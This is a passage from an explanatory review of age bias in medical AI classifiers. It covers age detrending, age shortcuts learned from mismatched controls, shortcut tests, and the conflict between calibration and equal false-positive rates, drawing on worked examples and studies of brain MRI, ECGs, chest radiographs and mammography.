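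With the raw measurements, the wrongly flagged controls were nearly five years older than the other controls, and the missed patients were about three years younger than the other patients. Detrending removed both differences and resulted in seven fewer wrongly flagged controls and three fewer missed patients.

The patients missed after detrending were on average three years older than those missed before it. This fits the worked example, in which detrending finds more of the younger patients but misses more of the older ones.

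Giving the classifier the person's age helped less. The wrongly flagged controls were still about two years older than the others, although with only 26 people that difference could be due to chance.

The team then ran the three versions on 445 people with mild cognitive impairment, a condition that sometimes develops into Alzheimer's disease. Over the next year, 85 of them developed Alzheimer's and 360 did not. With raw measurements, the classifier flagged 141 of the 360. Those 141 averaged 77.0 years old, compared with 73.6 for the rest. With detrended measurements, it flagged 135, who were slightly younger than the rest, at 74.4 against 75.2. So detrending hardly changed how many of the 360 the classifier flagged, but it changed which ones.

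After detrending, about 57% of the people the classifier flagged carried APOE ε4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's, compared with 40% of those it cleared. With raw measurements the figures were 52% and 42%, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of the flags made after detrending may therefore be early warnings of the disease. Among the ADNI participants, whom the team followed for longer, the detrended version's accuracy rose from 63.0% at one year to 70.8% at three years, as more of the people it had flagged developed the disease.

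Detrending with a straight line assumes that healthy people change at the same rate at every age, but the studies of healthy ageing described earlier found that brain volume falls faster in later life. The method also needs healthy controls spread evenly across the age range, because a line fitted mostly to people in their 70s may be wrong for people of 55 or 90.

Falahati and colleagues also saw signs of overcorrection in older patients. After detrending, the hippocampus looked slightly healthier with age in people with Alzheimer's disease or mild cognitive impairment. This may be because brain loss slows with age in people with the disease, as Holland and colleagues had found earlier, while it speeds up in healthy people. If so, subtracting the healthy rate of loss removes too much from older patients and makes their disease harder to detect. In the worked example, this would mean that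 the disease adds less than 2 to *x* at older ages, and no age correction can restore the missing difference.

### Do current deep networks have the same problem?

The classifiers in these experiments were simple and used measurements extracted by other software. A deep network processes the whole image and can estimate age from it, so in principle it could learn to allow for ageing by itself. In the worked example with matched groups, the best possible score rises with *x* and falls with age, because a value of 1.5 is more suspicious at 60 than at 80. But if the patients in the training set are older than the healthy people, training also pushes the network to raise its score with age.

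Frotscher, Baumgartner and Wolfers (2025), in *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging*, tested six deep networks trained on nearly 3,000 scans of healthy people aged 6 to 89, without any examples of disease. Some learn to redraw a healthy brain, then mark where a new scan differs from the redrawn version by more than a set threshold. Others compare a scan's features with those of healthy brains. Because these networks never see a patient in training, they can't learn that patients tend to be older.

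Frotscher and colleagues ran six networks on 725 scans from a study of ageing in healthy people and counted how many voxels (the tiny blocks that make up a 3D scan) each network wrongly marked as abnormal. The share of wrongly marked voxels rose with age in all six, and the researchers think the networks mistook normal ageing for disease. The networks that were best at finding disease generally had less age bias, but they still had some.

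The networks may also have marked old brains partly because the training data included fewer of them. More than half of the training scans came from studies of children and young adults. Training on only 3% of the scans changed the results little for most networks, but this doesn't show whether the mix of ages affects the results, because the smaller sample had the same mix.

The other possible explanation is that some of the marks are correct. The team set the thresholds using scans with several kinds of damage, including white-matter hyperintensities, the bright spots that most people over 70 have. If the network marks such a spot in a healthy 75-year-old, it has found a real change, but the test counts the mark as an error.

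How well the six networks outlined brain tumours mostly did not depend on age, and only one did significantly worse in older patients. We would expect this if the bias comes from disease looking like normal ageing, because tumours resemble normal ageing much less than gradual brain shrinkage does.

*PD-Diag-Net* (2025) describes a deep network that detects Parkinson's disease on brain MRI, with a component that corrects for normal ageing. When the researchers replaced that component with a simple classification step, accuracy on scans from outside the training data fell by about 9%. This suggests that the rest of the network didn't fully allow for ageing, but it doesn't show that the extra errors were mainly on older people's scans.

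In imaging outside the brain, *Robust Mitigation of Age-Dependent Confounding Effects via Sample-Difficulty Decorrelation* (2026) reports that classifiers' false positive rate and sensitivity both vary with age on two radiology datasets, but it attributes the gaps to shortcuts the models learned in training.

### Adult models and healthy children

If ageing causes false positives only because it resembles disease, then healthy young patients should also get false positives when their anatomy resembles disease in adults. Children's hearts provide a test because they are larger relative to the chest than adults' hearts. Doctors therefore accept a higher cardiothoracic ratio in children before calling a heart enlarged.

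Erdman, Heller and colleagues (2025), in *Lack of children in public medical imaging data*, trained deep networks to detect enlarged hearts on four collections of chest radiographs, mostly of adults. They set each network's threshold to maximise the sum of sensitivity and specificity on separate images from the same collection. Then they ran the networks on radiographs of healthy children aged 10 or under from a hospital in Vietnam.

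The younger the children were, the more often the networks wrongly flagged them. The correlation between age and false positive rate was −0.93, and the pattern was the same whichever collection the team used for training. In a Microsoft Research post with the same title, Lu, Hua and Erdman report error rates as high as 50% in children under about one year old. The final version of the study appeared in *Nature Health*. Cincinnati Children's, the hospital that led the work, reports in its summary, *Was This AI Tool Tested in Children?* (2026), that children under two were the most likely to be wrongly flagged.

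The high correlation is based on average rates at each age, so age may not predict well which individual children a network will flag. The training data also included almost no infants, so unfamiliar images could explain some of the errors. The team tested one version of this explanation by matching the contrast of the children's images to that of the adults' images, and the errors remained. Heart size is the most likely cause, since that is the feature the networks had learned to detect.

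The same networks showed no consistent age bias in healthy adults, even though the wider heart and narrower rib cage described earlier would lead us to expect more false positives in older people. Perhaps these changes are small compared with ordinary differences between adults, or the collections differ in which older people they count as healthy. Even when normal ageing is known to resemble a disease, a particular model may not flag older people more often.

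## How does a model learn to use age as a shortcut, and how is that tested?

Healthy older patients can also get high scores because of who is in the training data. If the diseased patients in a collection are older than the healthy ones, a network makes fewer errors in training by estimating age from the image and raising the score for older people. This can happen even if the disease looks nothing like ageing. The size of the age gap depends largely on how researchers choose the healthy controls. Researchers test for the shortcut by changing how much information about age a network holds and checking whether its errors change too.

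### How an age gap in training moves the scores

Suppose a disease adds 2 to a measurement *x* and ageing adds nothing, with the same noise as in the earlier worked example. A dataset has 100 diseased patients, 80 aged 70 and 20 aged 50, and 100 healthy people, 20 aged 70 and 80 aged 50. A program that ignored *x* and called every 70-year-old diseased and every 50-year-old healthy would be right 80% of the time.

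A network does better by combining age with *x*. In this collection, the odds that a 70-year-old has the disease are 4 to 1 before anyone looks at *x*, and the odds for a 50-year-old are 1 to 4. The measurement multiplies those odds by exp(2*x* − 2), which is how much more often that value of *x* occurs in diseased people than in healthy ones:

odds of disease at 70 = 4 × exp(2*x* − 2)

odds of disease at 50 = ¼ × exp(2*x* − 2)

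A score of 0.5 corresponds to odds of 1, so using the same 0.5 score threshold for everyone means using a different cut-off on *x* at each age.

| | Flags when *x* is at least | FPR | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses age, patient is 50 | 1.69 | 5% | 62% |
| Uses age, patient is 70 | 0.31 | 38% | 95% |
| Ignores age | 1 | 16% | 84% |

Using age raises accuracy on this collection from 84% to 89%, so training pushes the network towards using it. At a clinic that saw equal numbers of 50- and 70-year-olds, with the disease equally common in both groups, accuracy would fall to 79%, which is worse than ignoring age. The AUROC within each age group stays at 0.92 throughout.

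If the healthy people in the collection had been as old as the patients, the starting odds of disease would have been the same at both ages, and age would not have helped the network predict disease. Matching the two groups by age therefore removes this cause of age bias, but not the bias caused by ageing itself.

### Controls who were 13 years too young

Some of the clearest evidence comes from electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical signal. Atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke, often comes and goes, so a ten-second ECG can easily miss it. In 2019, Attia and colleagues published a neural network that uses an ECG with a normal rhythm to estimate whether the patient has atrial fibrillation at other times.

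In *Single-lead electrocardiogram Artificial Intelligence model with risk factors*, Dupulthys, Dujardin and colleagues (2023) point out that the controls in the earlier study's test set were on average 13.3 years younger than the patients. They applied nearly the same selection rules to records from a Belgian hospital. For each patient in the test set, the rules take a normal ECG from the month before the first one showing atrial fibrillation. For each control, they take the first normal ECG on file, however old it is. The controls would be younger anyway because atrial fibrillation is more common in older people, but the rules widen the gap. The median age in the Belgian test set was 76 for patients and 57 for controls.

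The team then built a second collection, in which they matched each of 13,479 patient ECGs with four control ECGs from people of the same age and sex. They trained one network on each collection and tested each network on both collections. For comparison, they trained a simple classifier on 17 risk factors, including age, sex and high blood pressure, but not ECGs.

| Controls in training | Controls in the test | AUROC, ECG network | AUROC, risk factors only |
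|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatched | Mismatched | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Mismatched | Age-matched | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Age-matched | Mismatched | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Age-matched | Age-matched | 0.76 | 0.67 |

When patients and controls differed in age, the classifier given no ECG data did slightly better than the network. That classifier relied most on age, and its AUROC fell to 0.65 when patients and controls were the same age. A test with age-mismatched controls therefore largely measures how well a model can tell old people from young ones.

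On age-matched patients, the ECG network reached 0.76 whichever collection it had trained on, so training on mismatched controls didn't make it worse at ranking people of the same age. But that training did lead the network to extract features from an ECG that correlated more strongly with age than with atrial fibrillation. The original network shows how this affects patients. According to a follow-up letter from its developers, cited by Dupulthys and colleagues, its sensitivity rose and its specificity fell with age, so a larger share of healthy people got false positives at older ages.

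A model trained on age-matched controls had an AUROC that did not differ significantly between age groups from 40 to 90. With mismatched controls, the AUROC varied much more between age groups. The Belgian team's conclusion that matching produces an unbiased model goes a little beyond its evidence, because the team reports the AUROC at each age but not the FPR, and so could miss a uniform shift in older people's scores.

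Testing a model across a wide age range can inflate its measured performance. A network by Hygrell and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.80 in people aged 65 and over, but only 0.62 in two screening studies where everyone was 75 or 76. The Belgian network for the same kind of single-lead ECG scored 0.72 in its own patients of that age, though the comparison is rough because those were hospital patients and Hygrell's participants came from population screening.

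### Mismatched controls in imaging

Some early COVID-19 studies had a more extreme age mismatch. They compared chest radiographs of adults who had COVID-19 with a public collection of pneumonia radiographs from children aged one to five. A model could do well on such data just by telling adults from children.

Developers often had no way to check for such problems. In *Public Covid-19 X-ray datasets and their impact on model bias*, Garcia Santa Cruz, Bossa and colleagues (2021) found more than a hundred public datasets, but only nine had enough documentation to judge their risk of bias. Most of the datasets behind 201 published papers were not among the nine. They also warn that when developers merge collections, a model can learn to recognise which collection an image came from. The children's images came from a different source than the adults', so we can't tell how much of any model's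 success was due to age.

In PAPILA, a public collection of retinal photographs, the healthy participants are younger than those with glaucoma. Excluding suspected cases, the collection covers 420 eyes from 210 people. Sharma took RETFound, a network pretrained on 1.6 million retinal images, and trained its last layers further on PAPILA, much as a developer would to build a glaucoma detector. The AUROC hardly changed, going from 0.826 to between 0.827 and 0.837 in three runs. A developer who checked only the AUROC would have missed that the correlation between glaucoma score and age in healthy eyes rose from 0.26 to between 0.47 and 0.50.

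Even before this extra training, the ten healthy eyes with the highest scores belonged to people 15 years older on average than those with the ten lowest scores. The two groups had similar cup-to-disc ratios, a standard glaucoma measurement that compares the size of the hollow in the optic disc with that of the whole disc. Ten eyes per group is too few to rule out a modest difference in this ratio.

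Sharma also varied the controls, using a larger retinal collection called ODIR-5K. Two runs used the same network and the same 316 eyes labelled as glaucoma, and each run also had 2,500 control eyes without glaucoma. The controls were a random sample in the first run and mostly from younger people in the second, which widened the age gap between the glaucoma and control eyes from 5.3 to 9.3 years. Removing the information about age and sex from the RETFound features lowered the AUROC by 0.030 in the first run and by 0.058 in the second, so changing only the controls nearly doubled the classifier's reliance on age and sex.

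### The separation coefficient

To test whether a shortcut causes uneven errors, researchers need a number for how uneven the errors are. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, use the separation coefficient. They record whether the model flags each patient at its threshold, then fit two logistic curves against age. One uses only patients without the disease and describes the FPR, and the other uses only patients with the disease and describes sensitivity:

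ln(FPR ÷ (1 − FPR)) = *a* + *b* × age

ln(sensitivity ÷ (1 − sensitivity)) = *c* + *d* × age

The separation coefficient *s* is the average size of the two slopes, ignoring their signs:

*s* = (|*b*| + |*d*|) ÷ 2

It is 0 when neither rate rises or falls steadily with age. The change per decade is exp(10 × *s*) − 1, so a coefficient of 0.0384 gives exp(0.384) − 1 = 0.47, or 47%.

The 47% change is in the odds of a flag, not in the rate itself. If both slopes were 0.0384, an FPR of 10% at age 50 would rise to 14% at 60 and 26% at 80, and a sensitivity of 80% would rise to 85% after one decade.

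Ignoring the signs also means that a model that flags too many healthy older people can have the same coefficient as one that flags too many healthy younger people. A model that makes most of its errors on middle-aged people could have a coefficient near 0, because the curves can only rise steadily or fall steadily.

### The shortcut test, step by step

Brown and colleagues call a model's use of age a shortcut if it makes errors more uneven across ages without adding much accuracy. They tested for this in networks that detect fluid around the lungs on chest radiographs from the US National Institutes of Health.

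Ordinary networks of this kind already carried some information about age. A simple readout of their features estimated patients' ages with an average error of 11.9 years. Guessing the average age for everyone gave an error of 13.6 years, and a network that the team trained specifically to predict age had an error of 6.4. Errors also varied with age. For the three chest findings the team studied, the separation coefficients were between 0.01 and 0.02, or about 11% to 22% per decade. These two facts don't show that the age information causes the uneven errors, so the team varied the amount of age information:

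1. Add a second output, called an age-prediction head, to the network. The disease output and the age output both read the same features.
2. Multiply the adjustments that the age head makes to those features during training by a chosen strength, called gradient scaling. A positive strength makes the features carry more information about age, a negative strength strips it out, and a strength of zero gives an ordinary model.
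3. Train models at 25 different strengths, five times each with different random seeds, for a total of 125 models.
4. Freeze each model's features, train a simple readout to estimate age from them, and record its average error. A larger error means the features carry less information about age.
5. Measure each model's AUROC and separation coefficient, and leave out models with an AUROC below 0.8.
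6. Rank the models by age error and by separation coefficient, then correlate the two rankings.

A negative correlation means that models with less age information have more even errors, which is the sign of a shortcut.

The team checked that the test works by running it on three versions of the training data. They made the biased version by preferentially dropping older patients without fluid and younger patients with it. They made the balanced version by dropping patients until those with and without fluid were roughly matched in age.

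| Training data | Patients with fluid are older by | Correlation | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | −0.224 (*p* = 0.016) | 0.882 |
| Biased | 11.2 years | −0.668 (*p* < 0.001) | 0.901 |
| Balanced | about 0 | 0.116 (not significant) | 0.883 |

The results follow the pattern in the worked example. A wide age gap raised the AUROC slightly, because age helped predict the label, but it also made the errors much more uneven. Even the three-year gap in the original data produced a weak shortcut. Balancing the ages removed this shortcut without lowering the AUROC.

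The test shows whether a shortcut is present but not how much harm it does. It works only if the 25 strengths produce a wide range of age information, from almost none to nearly as much as in a network trained to predict age. The *p*-values describe differences between models that the team tested on the same patients, so if the test set has few old patients with the disease, all 125 separation coefficients may be unreliable. The test also requires retraining the model many times, which a hospital that buys a finished product can't do.

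### Why a model that encodes age may not be using it

A model encodes age if a simple readout can recover the patient's age from its features. A model must encode age to use it as a shortcut, but encoding age doesn't prove that it does. A classifier's last step is usually a weighted sum of its features, and the weights can leave out or cancel the age information.

Brown and colleagues showed this by comparing models that had similar amounts of age information, with age errors between 8.5 and 9.5 years. The average separation coefficient was 0.0016 (1.6% per decade) for models trained on the balanced data and 0.0384 (47% per decade) for models trained on the biased data.

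Sharma found a similar mismatch on PAPILA between how much age information a model encodes and how much it uses. RETFound's features contained much more information about age than those of DINOv2, which was trained on everyday photographs. But removing age and sex lowered the AUROC by 0.090 for DINOv2 and by 0.057 for RETFound.

A model can also depend little on age even when the disease is strongly linked to it. In ODIR-5K, age and sex alone predict cataract with an AUROC of 0.725. The classifiers still reached 0.955 to 0.961 on 307 pairs of eyes with and without cataract from people of similar age, where age and sex did not help predict the disease. A cataract clouds the lens, so a classifier can detect it without estimating age.

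### An acne model with uneven errors but no clear shortcut

Brown and colleagues also ran their test on a network that recognises skin conditions in pictures from US teledermatology clinics. Acne was the most common condition, and patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others. The model's features carried a lot of information about age, and the model was considerably less sensitive to acne in older patients.

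The separation coefficient ranged from 0.058 to 0.076. At 0.076, the odds change by a factor of about 2.1 per decade of age, which is a 113% increase or a 53% decrease, depending on the direction. The team reports the 53% decrease, which is consistent with sensitivity falling with age.

This looks like a typical shortcut, with a large age gap, strong encoding of age and uneven errors. But models with less age information did not have reliably more even errors (correlation −0.177, *p* = 0.07). Other possible explanations the team lists include differences in how a condition looks across groups, too few training examples from some groups, and lower-quality labels or images. If the cause is a shortage of older patients with acne, collecting more of their images should help more than removing age from the features.

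The acne model's correlation of −0.177 is not much weaker than the −0.224 that counted as a shortcut in the original chest data, so the two models differ less than the verdicts suggest. The acne model may therefore use age as a shortcut to some extent, but this is unlikely to be the main reason for its uneven errors.

### Newer tests

Sharma's test, from November 2026, avoids training 125 networks by using the features of one that is already trained. Age and sex each correspond roughly to a direction in those features. The test removes both directions, retrains a simple disease classifier on what is left, and measures how much the AUROC falls. A fall could mean that the classifier was using age as a shortcut, or that ageing and the disease change the image in similar ways.

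To separate these explanations, the test repeats the procedure on pairs of one diseased and one healthy person of the same sex, at most two years apart. Age no longer predicts the disease within these pairs, so a fall in accuracy due to a shortcut should disappear, whereas one due to shared appearance should remain. Removing any two directions lowers accuracy slightly, so the test also subtracts the fall measured after randomly shuffling ages and sexes between people.

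Sharma applied the test to 12 combinations of network, dataset and disease, covering glaucoma, enlarged hearts and fluid around the lungs. Removing age and sex lowered the AUROC in all 12, by between 0.008 and 0.090. After matching, any remaining fall was within 0.005, the smallest difference the test can resolve. The PAPILA dataset had only 79 usable pairs, too few to match on sex as well as age. For enlarged hearts, matching on age alone left a small fall that disappeared after matching on sex too, so an audit using only age matching would have made a sex shortcut look like biology.

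Despite these results, ageing could still resemble glaucoma or heart disease, because the matched test could easily miss a moderate overlap. When Sharma altered the features so that diseased eyes looked older than they were, removing age and sex lowered the AUROC by 0.125 across all patients but by only 0.007 in the matched test. The fall was smaller in the matched test because the classifier recovered most of the lost information from other features.

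Sharma also uses "shortcut" more broadly than Brown and colleagues. Sharma's test counts any use of the link between age and disease as a shortcut, even if the link is real and improves accuracy, while Brown's team excludes uses of age that make the model considerably more accurate.

Other tools look for shortcuts without retraining a classifier on matched patients, but their evidence on age is weaker. Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026), in *ShortKit-ML*, offer free software that combines more than 20 detection methods. They ran 13 of these on features from two collections of chest radiographs, comparing patients aged 60 or over with younger ones. In one collection, CheXpert, six or seven of the 13 methods flagged age. However, three of the 13 always flag a shortcut, even on artificial data that has none. Of the other ten, three or four flagged age in CheXpert and two did in the other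 collection. The team notes that a flag shows the features carry information about age, but doesn't prove that a disease classifier uses it.

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) describes OSCAR, a method for finding the parts of an image that a model uses as a shortcut. It compares the model under test with two others, one trained on balanced data and one trained to predict the patient's sex, by ranking the regions of the image by their importance to each model. If the tested model and the sex predictor differ from the balanced model in the same regions, the tested model is probably using sex as a shortcut. The team tried OSCAR on chest radiographs and on brain MRI scans of people with and without Alzheimer's disease, but did not use it to look for age shortcuts.

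## When is a higher score for an older patient correct?

A higher score for an older patient is correct when that patient is more likely to have the disease. Many diseases become more common with age, so a model that ignored age would underestimate the risk of many older patients. But accurate scores produce more false positives among healthy older people, even when ageing looks nothing like the disease on a scan. Whether that is acceptable depends on what a clinic wants from the score and on whether the flagged people are healthy, since some may have undiagnosed disease.

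### A calibrated model with uneven false positives

Suppose researchers have removed the effect of normal ageing from a measurement *x*, for example by age detrending. Healthy people now average 0 at every age and diseased people average 2, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The disease affects 2% of 60-year-olds and 10% of 80-year-olds. (These numbers are invented, like those in the earlier examples.)

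A perfectly calibrated model starts from the odds of disease at the patient's age and multiplies them by exp(2*x* − 2), the same factor as in the shortcut example:

odds of disease at 60 = 1/49 × exp(2*x* − 2)

odds of disease at 80 = 1/9 × exp(2*x* − 2)

The clinic flags everyone whose risk is at least 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9. An 80-year-old already has those odds before the scan, so a scan that leaves them unchanged (*x* = 1) is enough for a flag. A 60-year-old starts at odds of 1 to 49, so the scan has to raise them by a factor of 5.4, which requires an *x* of 1.85.

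| | Age 60 | Age 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 2% | 10% |
| Flagged when *x* is at least | 1.85 | 1.00 |
| FPR | 3% | 16% |
| Sensitivity | 56% | 84% |
| Share of flagged patients who have the disease | 26% | 37% |
| AUROC within this age | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The model flags healthy 80-year-olds five times as often as healthy 60-year-olds, even though every predicted risk is correct and *x* is unaffected by normal ageing. A gap in FPR alone therefore doesn't prove that a model is miscalibrated.

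The separation coefficient has the same weakness. For the two ages in the table it is 0.079 (about 120% per decade), about twice the 0.0384 that Brown and colleagues measured in the chest models they deliberately trained on biased data.

The same problem arises with real results. In *Robust Mitigation of Age-Dependent Confounding Effects via Sample-Difficulty Decorrelation*, the odds that an ordinary network flagged a patient for an enlarged heart rose by about 43% per decade of age in patients without the condition and 26% in patients with it. The paper attributes this to a shortcut, but the condition was also more common in older patients, so the pattern also fits a calibrated model, which would flag more older people in both groups.

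### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

Some unevenness is unavoidable. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) considered a score that covers two groups. People might want it to be calibrated within each group, to have the same average for healthy people in both groups, and to have the same average for diseased people in both groups. They proved that all three conditions can hold only if prevalence is equal in the two groups or prediction is perfect.

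The argument is short. Calibrated scores match the observed frequency of disease, so the scores in a group add up to the number of diseased people in it. Let *p* be the prevalence, *h* the average score of healthy people and *d* the average score of diseased people. Then, per person:

(1 − *p*) × *h* + *p* × *d* = *p*

which rearranges to

*h* = (1 − *d*) × *p* ÷ (1 − *p*)

In the example, *h* is (1 − *d*)/49 at age 60 and (1 − *d*)/9 at age 80. If *d* is the same at both ages, *h* can be the same only when *d* is 1 and *h* is 0, which is perfect prediction. If diseased people had an average score of 0.4 at both ages, healthy people would average 0.012 at 60 and 0.067 at 80. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that coming close to all three conditions requires nearly equal prevalence or nearly perfect prediction.

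Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved a matching result for flags. It uses the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged patients who have the disease:

FPR = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV × sensitivity

If the positive predictive value and sensitivity are the same at 60 and 80, the false positive rate must be 49/9, or about 5.4, times as high at 80 as at 60.

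Both papers grew out of a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to get a high-risk label. The tool's defenders replied that a given score meant the same risk for both groups. Both claims were true because the recorded rate of reoffending was higher among black defendants (51%) than among white defendants (39%).

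Even a modest difference in prevalence between groups has a large effect. *Predictably unequal* (Paulus and Kent, 2020) gives the example of a medical test with 80% sensitivity and a 20% false positive rate. Half of those who test positive have the outcome in a group where its prevalence is 20%, compared with 63% in a group where its prevalence is 30%. For positive and negative results to mean the same in both groups, the false positive rate in the second group would have to rise from 20% to about 39%.

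Reich and Vijaykumar (2020) proved in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* that a calibrated score can avoid this conflict at one chosen threshold, giving both groups equal FPR and equal sensitivity, if the data are informative enough. In the example, a clinic could flag everyone with an *x* of at least 1.03, which gives an FPR of 15% and a sensitivity of 83% at both ages. It could then score each flagged person at the average risk of flagged people their age, and each unflagged person at the average risk of unflagged people their age. The 60-year-olds would score either 0.4% or 10.1%, and the 80-year-olds either 2.1% or 38%. Every score would match the observed frequency, and a threshold of 10% would separate the flagged from the unflagged at both ages.

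The score loses detail. A 60-year-old with an *x* of 1.03 has a real risk of 2%, and one with an *x* of 3 has a risk of 53%, but both would score 10.1%. Reich and Vijaykumar's method searches for the most accurate score of this kind, which would lose less detail than this crude version. Still, it would have to give some 60-year-olds a score of at least 10% when their real risk is lower. The exception also means that Paulus and Kent go slightly too far when they write that a well-calibrated model can never have the same sensitivity and specificity in two groups with different outcome rates.

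### Equal error rates or accurate risk?

The argument for equal error rates is based on the harm to healthy people who are flagged. They may have more scans, a biopsy and weeks of worry, and they gain nothing from the score being right on average. Kleinberg and colleagues observe that healthy people in the higher-scoring group have done nothing to warrant their higher scores. Chouldechova shows that when a flag brings a fixed penalty, the difference between two groups' average penalties is the penalty multiplied by the difference in their flag rates. In the example, 13 more of every 100 healthy people have unnecessary tests at 80 than at 60.

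False alarms can also discourage people from returning for screening. In *Breast Cancer Incidence After a False-Positive Mammography Result*, Mao, He and colleagues (2023) compared 45,213 Swedish women who had a false-positive mammogram with 452,130 similar women whom radiologists had not recalled. Of the women with a false positive, 84.6% attended the next screening, compared with 86.5% of the others.

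The argument for accurate risk scores starts from treatment decisions. Under Reich and Vijaykumar's model of a decision-maker, 10% is the right risk threshold if missing a disease is nine times as bad as a false alarm. A clinic could get equal error rates in the example by scoring people on *x* alone. If half its patients were 60 and half were 80, it would flag everyone with an *x* of at least 1.28, and its FPR would be 10% and its sensitivity 77% at both ages.

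| Per 1,000 people | Age 60: diseases found | Age 60: false alarms | Age 80: diseases found | Age 80: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated at each age | 11 | 32 | 84 | 143 |
| Ignores age | 15 | 99 | 77 | 91 |

When the score ignores age, both groups do worse by the clinic's weighting. The 60-year-olds get 4 more early diagnoses, which the clinic values as much as avoiding 36 false alarms, but they also get 67 more false alarms. The 80-year-olds get 52 fewer false alarms but 7 more missed diseases, which the clinic counts as 63 false alarms. A score of 10% would also mean a real risk of 3% at 60 and 16% at 80. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that anyone who knew this would have a reason to treat the same score differently in different groups.

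Miscalibration does harm in practice. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (2022) cites research on the Framingham score, a long-established estimate of heart-disease risk. It reports that the score overestimated risk in both women and men, and that using it at thresholds of about 20% and above did more harm than good.

Paulus and Kent argue that the case for accurate risk scores is usually stronger in medicine than in the courts. A defendant always wants a low score, but a patient deciding about a biopsy wants a correct one, because an unnecessary biopsy and a missed cancer are both bad. They see fairness between groups as a separate concern when patients compete for something scarce, such as a transplant or an intensive care bed, or when a high score leads to coercion, such as quarantine. By that reasoning, a hospital that used AI scores to ration MRI appointments would have to consider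 fairness between age groups as well as accuracy.

The argument for accurate risk also depends on two assumptions, which Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) describe in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*. People at higher risk must benefit more from the intervention, and there must be enough of it for everyone. The first assumption may not hold in old age. Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause symptoms in a patient's lifetime, and an 80-year-old has fewer years left in which a slow cancer could do harm. An 80-year-old with a 10% risk may therefore gain less from a biopsy than a 60-year-old with the same risk. This is a reason to set a different threshold for older patients while keeping the score itself accurate.

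For a flag that leads to a diagnostic test, accurate risk seems a better starting point than equal error rates, because equalising the error rates can leave both age groups worse off. The extra false alarms still harm healthy older people, and the clinic should account for that harm when it chooses a threshold.

### Are flagged people without a diagnosis healthy?

Everything so far assumes that researchers know who is healthy. In practice, "healthy" usually means that nobody has diagnosed the disease. If a share *u* of the supposedly healthy group has an undetected disease, the measured FPR is a mixture:

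measured FPR = (1 − *u*) × true FPR + *u* × sensitivity

For the 80-year-olds in the example, with a true FPR of 16% and a sensitivity of 84%, undetected disease in 5% of the "healthy" group would raise the measured FPR to 19%.

The formula also limits how much of the age gap undetected disease can explain. The mammogram scores in Nguyen's study correspond to roughly 28 flags per 100 cancer-free women in their 70s and 17 per 100 in their 50s. Even if the algorithm caught every hidden cancer, about 13% of the older women would need to have one to account for the difference. Radiologists in Bahl's study found 11 cancers per 1,000 exams in women aged 80 and over, so hidden cancers can explain very little of it.

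Hidden disease could matter much more for conditions that doctors don't routinely look for. Snel and Schulz (2026), in *Attributing Cohen's d*, found signs of undiagnosed disease among nominally healthy UK Biobank volunteers. The volunteers who most blurred their model's picture of diabetes had slightly higher long-term blood sugar than others of the same age and sex. Because the comparison matched people by age, it can't show whether hidden disease is more common in older volunteers.

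How often doctors test for a disease also affects who is recorded as healthy. Paulus and Kent note that recorded cancer diagnoses are an imperfect measure of how many people have cancer, since breast and thyroid cancers are diagnosed more often in communities that do more testing. Similarly, Norway's screening programme stops inviting women after 69, so an older woman's cancer may go unrecorded until it causes symptoms.

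Whether a high score counts as correct also depends on how long a study follows its patients. According to *Long-term risk of screen-detected and interval breast cancer after false-positive results*, most cancers that doctors wrongly rule out after an abnormal mammogram would surface within about two years, through symptoms or at the next screening. Yet women with a false positive still have a raised risk more than six years later, which suggests that some of them are more susceptible to cancer. A study that follows women for only one year, as Bahl's did, will therefore count some cancers that doctors missed as false positives, while a six-year study will credit the model with detecting some cancers that did not exist on the day of the scan. Because new cancers are more common at older ages, longer follow-up is likely to make more of the older women's false positives look correct.

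### Do high scores come before cancer?

The largest test of this comes from Norway. In *Artificial Intelligence Algorithm for Subclinical Breast Cancer Detection*, Gjesvik, Moshina and colleagues (2024) ran Lunit's commercial algorithm INSIGHT MMG on three consecutive screening exams from each of 116,495 women. None had a cancer diagnosis before the third exam. Radiologists found cancer in 1,265 women at that exam, and another 342 were diagnosed in the two years after it. The team looked at the exams with the highest 1% of scores.

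| Exam | Years before diagnosis | Share of later cancer patients flagged | Share of other women flagged | Flagged women who had a cancer diagnosis by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4–6 | 4.5% | 0.7% | 8% |
| Second | 2–4 | 8.6% | 0.7% | 15% |
| Third | 0–2 | 52.9% | 0.7% | 52% |

The last column is calculated from the team's counts. At the first exam, for instance, the algorithm flagged 73 women who later had cancer and 849 who did not. About 1.4% of all the women in the study were diagnosed with cancer, so a flag four to six years earlier meant nearly six times the average risk, although 92% of the flags were false alarms.

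Age explains some of this, because the women whose cancer radiologists found at the third exam were on average two years older than those who stayed cancer-free. But the team also compared each woman's two breasts, which are the same age. Four years before radiologists found the cancer, the breast that would develop it averaged 19.2 out of 100, against 9.5 for the other breast. That difference must come from something in the breast itself, such as an early tumour or tissue more likely to develop one.

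Smaller studies had similar results. In *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, an AI system gave its highest score to 9.1% of exams from women with a negative screening result, and to 41.9% of the previous screening exams of women whose cancer was later detected at screening. In *Diagnostic capabilities of artificial intelligence as an additional reader*, the AI flagged 7% of negative mammograms and 25% of the earlier mammograms of women who went on to have cancer. The researchers chose the threshold using the same images that produced the 7%, so that figure may be somewhat too low.

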